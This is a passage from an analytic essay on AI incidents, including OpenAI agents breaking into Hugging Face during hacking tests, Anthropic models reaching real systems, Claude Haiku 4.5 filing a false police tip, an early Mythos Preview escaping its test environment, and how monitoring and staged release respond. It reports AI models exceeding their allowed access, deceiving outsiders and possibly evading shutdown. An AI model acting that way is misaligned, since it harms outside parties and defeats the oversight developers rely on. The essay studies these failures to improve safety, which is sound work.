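The state also alleges that OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says it received an internal alert on 19 July and then confirmed the connection in an exchange with Hugging Face. In both accounts, the attack had ended days before OpenAI knew about it.

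OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). It also argued that every major AI lab faces this problem (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents give this argument some support, but a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

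California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This would be trivial for a company with more than $20 billion in annual revenue, though the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company much more.

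Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded more gently than the state did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he praised OpenAI's cooperation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* adds that he asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to build defences, and for details of the attack so that others could study them. Granting both requests would have given the people harmed by the attack some of the benefit of the lessons learned from it.

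### Claude on real websites

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. It reviewed more than 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests. The failure appeared before the models were released, but nobody stopped it before it affected other people's systems.

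Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that the company has since built. When a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal tests and found several mistakes in how staff had set up test environments, but says none led to a compromise of outside systems.

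On 9 October the company reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

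The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model, and nine months of public use since its release in October 2025 had not prevented the failure.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because customers' agents use the internet. Some failures that staff could have seen in a test may now appear first in a customer's work. Realistic copies of websites could reduce this problem, though they will not reproduce everything that happens on the real sites.

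### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more cautious about who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In its April risk update, Anthropic said the model was available to certain customers but not to the public. Its own staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work. The customers were organisations in the Project Glasswing programme, which gave them time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

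This release met the three conditions better than the break-in at Hugging Face did. Tests showed the model's skill at hacking before any customer had access to the model, Anthropic recognised the danger, and the company could withdraw access because it had kept the weights.

The benefit to defenders is less certain. VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent:

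217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 0.04

The list may understate the benefit if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first, or fixed some without updating the record. But finding flaws quickly is of limited use to an organisation that lacks the staff to fix them, which was also the weak point in Microsoft's patch system.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If the trend continued, other developers would have had similar models by about November. Anthropic could therefore give defenders a lead of at most about seven months, and it launched a restricted model for everyone two months into that period.

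Staged release also controls only what customers can do. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped its test environment while Anthropic was using it internally, and having fewer customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the false police tip. Developers need similar stages for their own use, starting with few users and close monitoring.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the failure or danger show early? | Did the company recognise it in time? | Could people undo it? |
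|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes, in limited staff use | Yes, before wider access | Mostly, but not the public post |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, more than six weeks before | No | Partly, since nobody can be sure of recovering copied data |
| False police tip | Yes, while the stakes were low | No, it took about two months | Yes, it had little effect |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes for access, but many flaws remain unfixed |

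Early signs existed in all four cases. Releasing the research model to the public would not have helped OpenAI prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the company already had the evidence in May and needed someone to act on it. This weakens the argument for wide release to discover failures, at least when a developer has not yet examined the records of its own tests. It does not affect OpenAI's other argument, that society needs time with each new level of capability to adapt.

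### Why incident reports cannot settle the matter

Companies choose which failures to publish. California says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the disclosures came in instalments, including six more incidents in September, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

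Suppose there were exactly 80 incidents, and OpenAI caught 20 of the 27 published ones before they harmed anyone. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 25 per cent (20 of 80), if it caught none of the other 53, to 91 per cent (73 of 80), if it caught all of them. Narrowing that range requires information about the unpublished incidents. The total also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so a company that never searches its records can appear to have the best safety record.

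A company's account of an incident can also mislead. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, called OpenAI's July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. But OpenAI's August account included the alert that its staff had failed to act on, a detail that is bad for publicity but much more useful to other developers.

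Nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had acted differently. If OpenAI had never tested the research model's hacking skills, Hugging Face would probably have escaped this attack, but OpenAI might have used the model for other work without knowing what it could do. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have prevented the attack and might never have learned how serious the problem was. The argument over GPT-2 has the same difficulty.

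Developers can answer some narrower questions by experiment. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise computer systems during the hacking test. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that customers faced a much smaller risk than Hugging Face did. It is weaker evidence about the risk from the next round of tests, in which a developer may again remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

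Failures that people recovered from also provide little evidence about ones they could not recover from. Suppose that each loss of control has the same small chance of becoming permanent. Even if that chance were 3.7 per cent, a run of 80 recoverable incidents would still occur about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05

Eighty recoveries are not enough to confidently rule out a 3 per cent risk of failing to recover from the next incident. That risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because more capable models may be better at avoiding detection or resisting shutdown.

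OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI identified the agents responsible a week after it ended. The company's new 30-minute rule would be fast enough for a similar attack if an alert sounded at the start. If a system could copy itself elsewhere within minutes, OpenAI would have to block the copying automatically or prevent it in advance.
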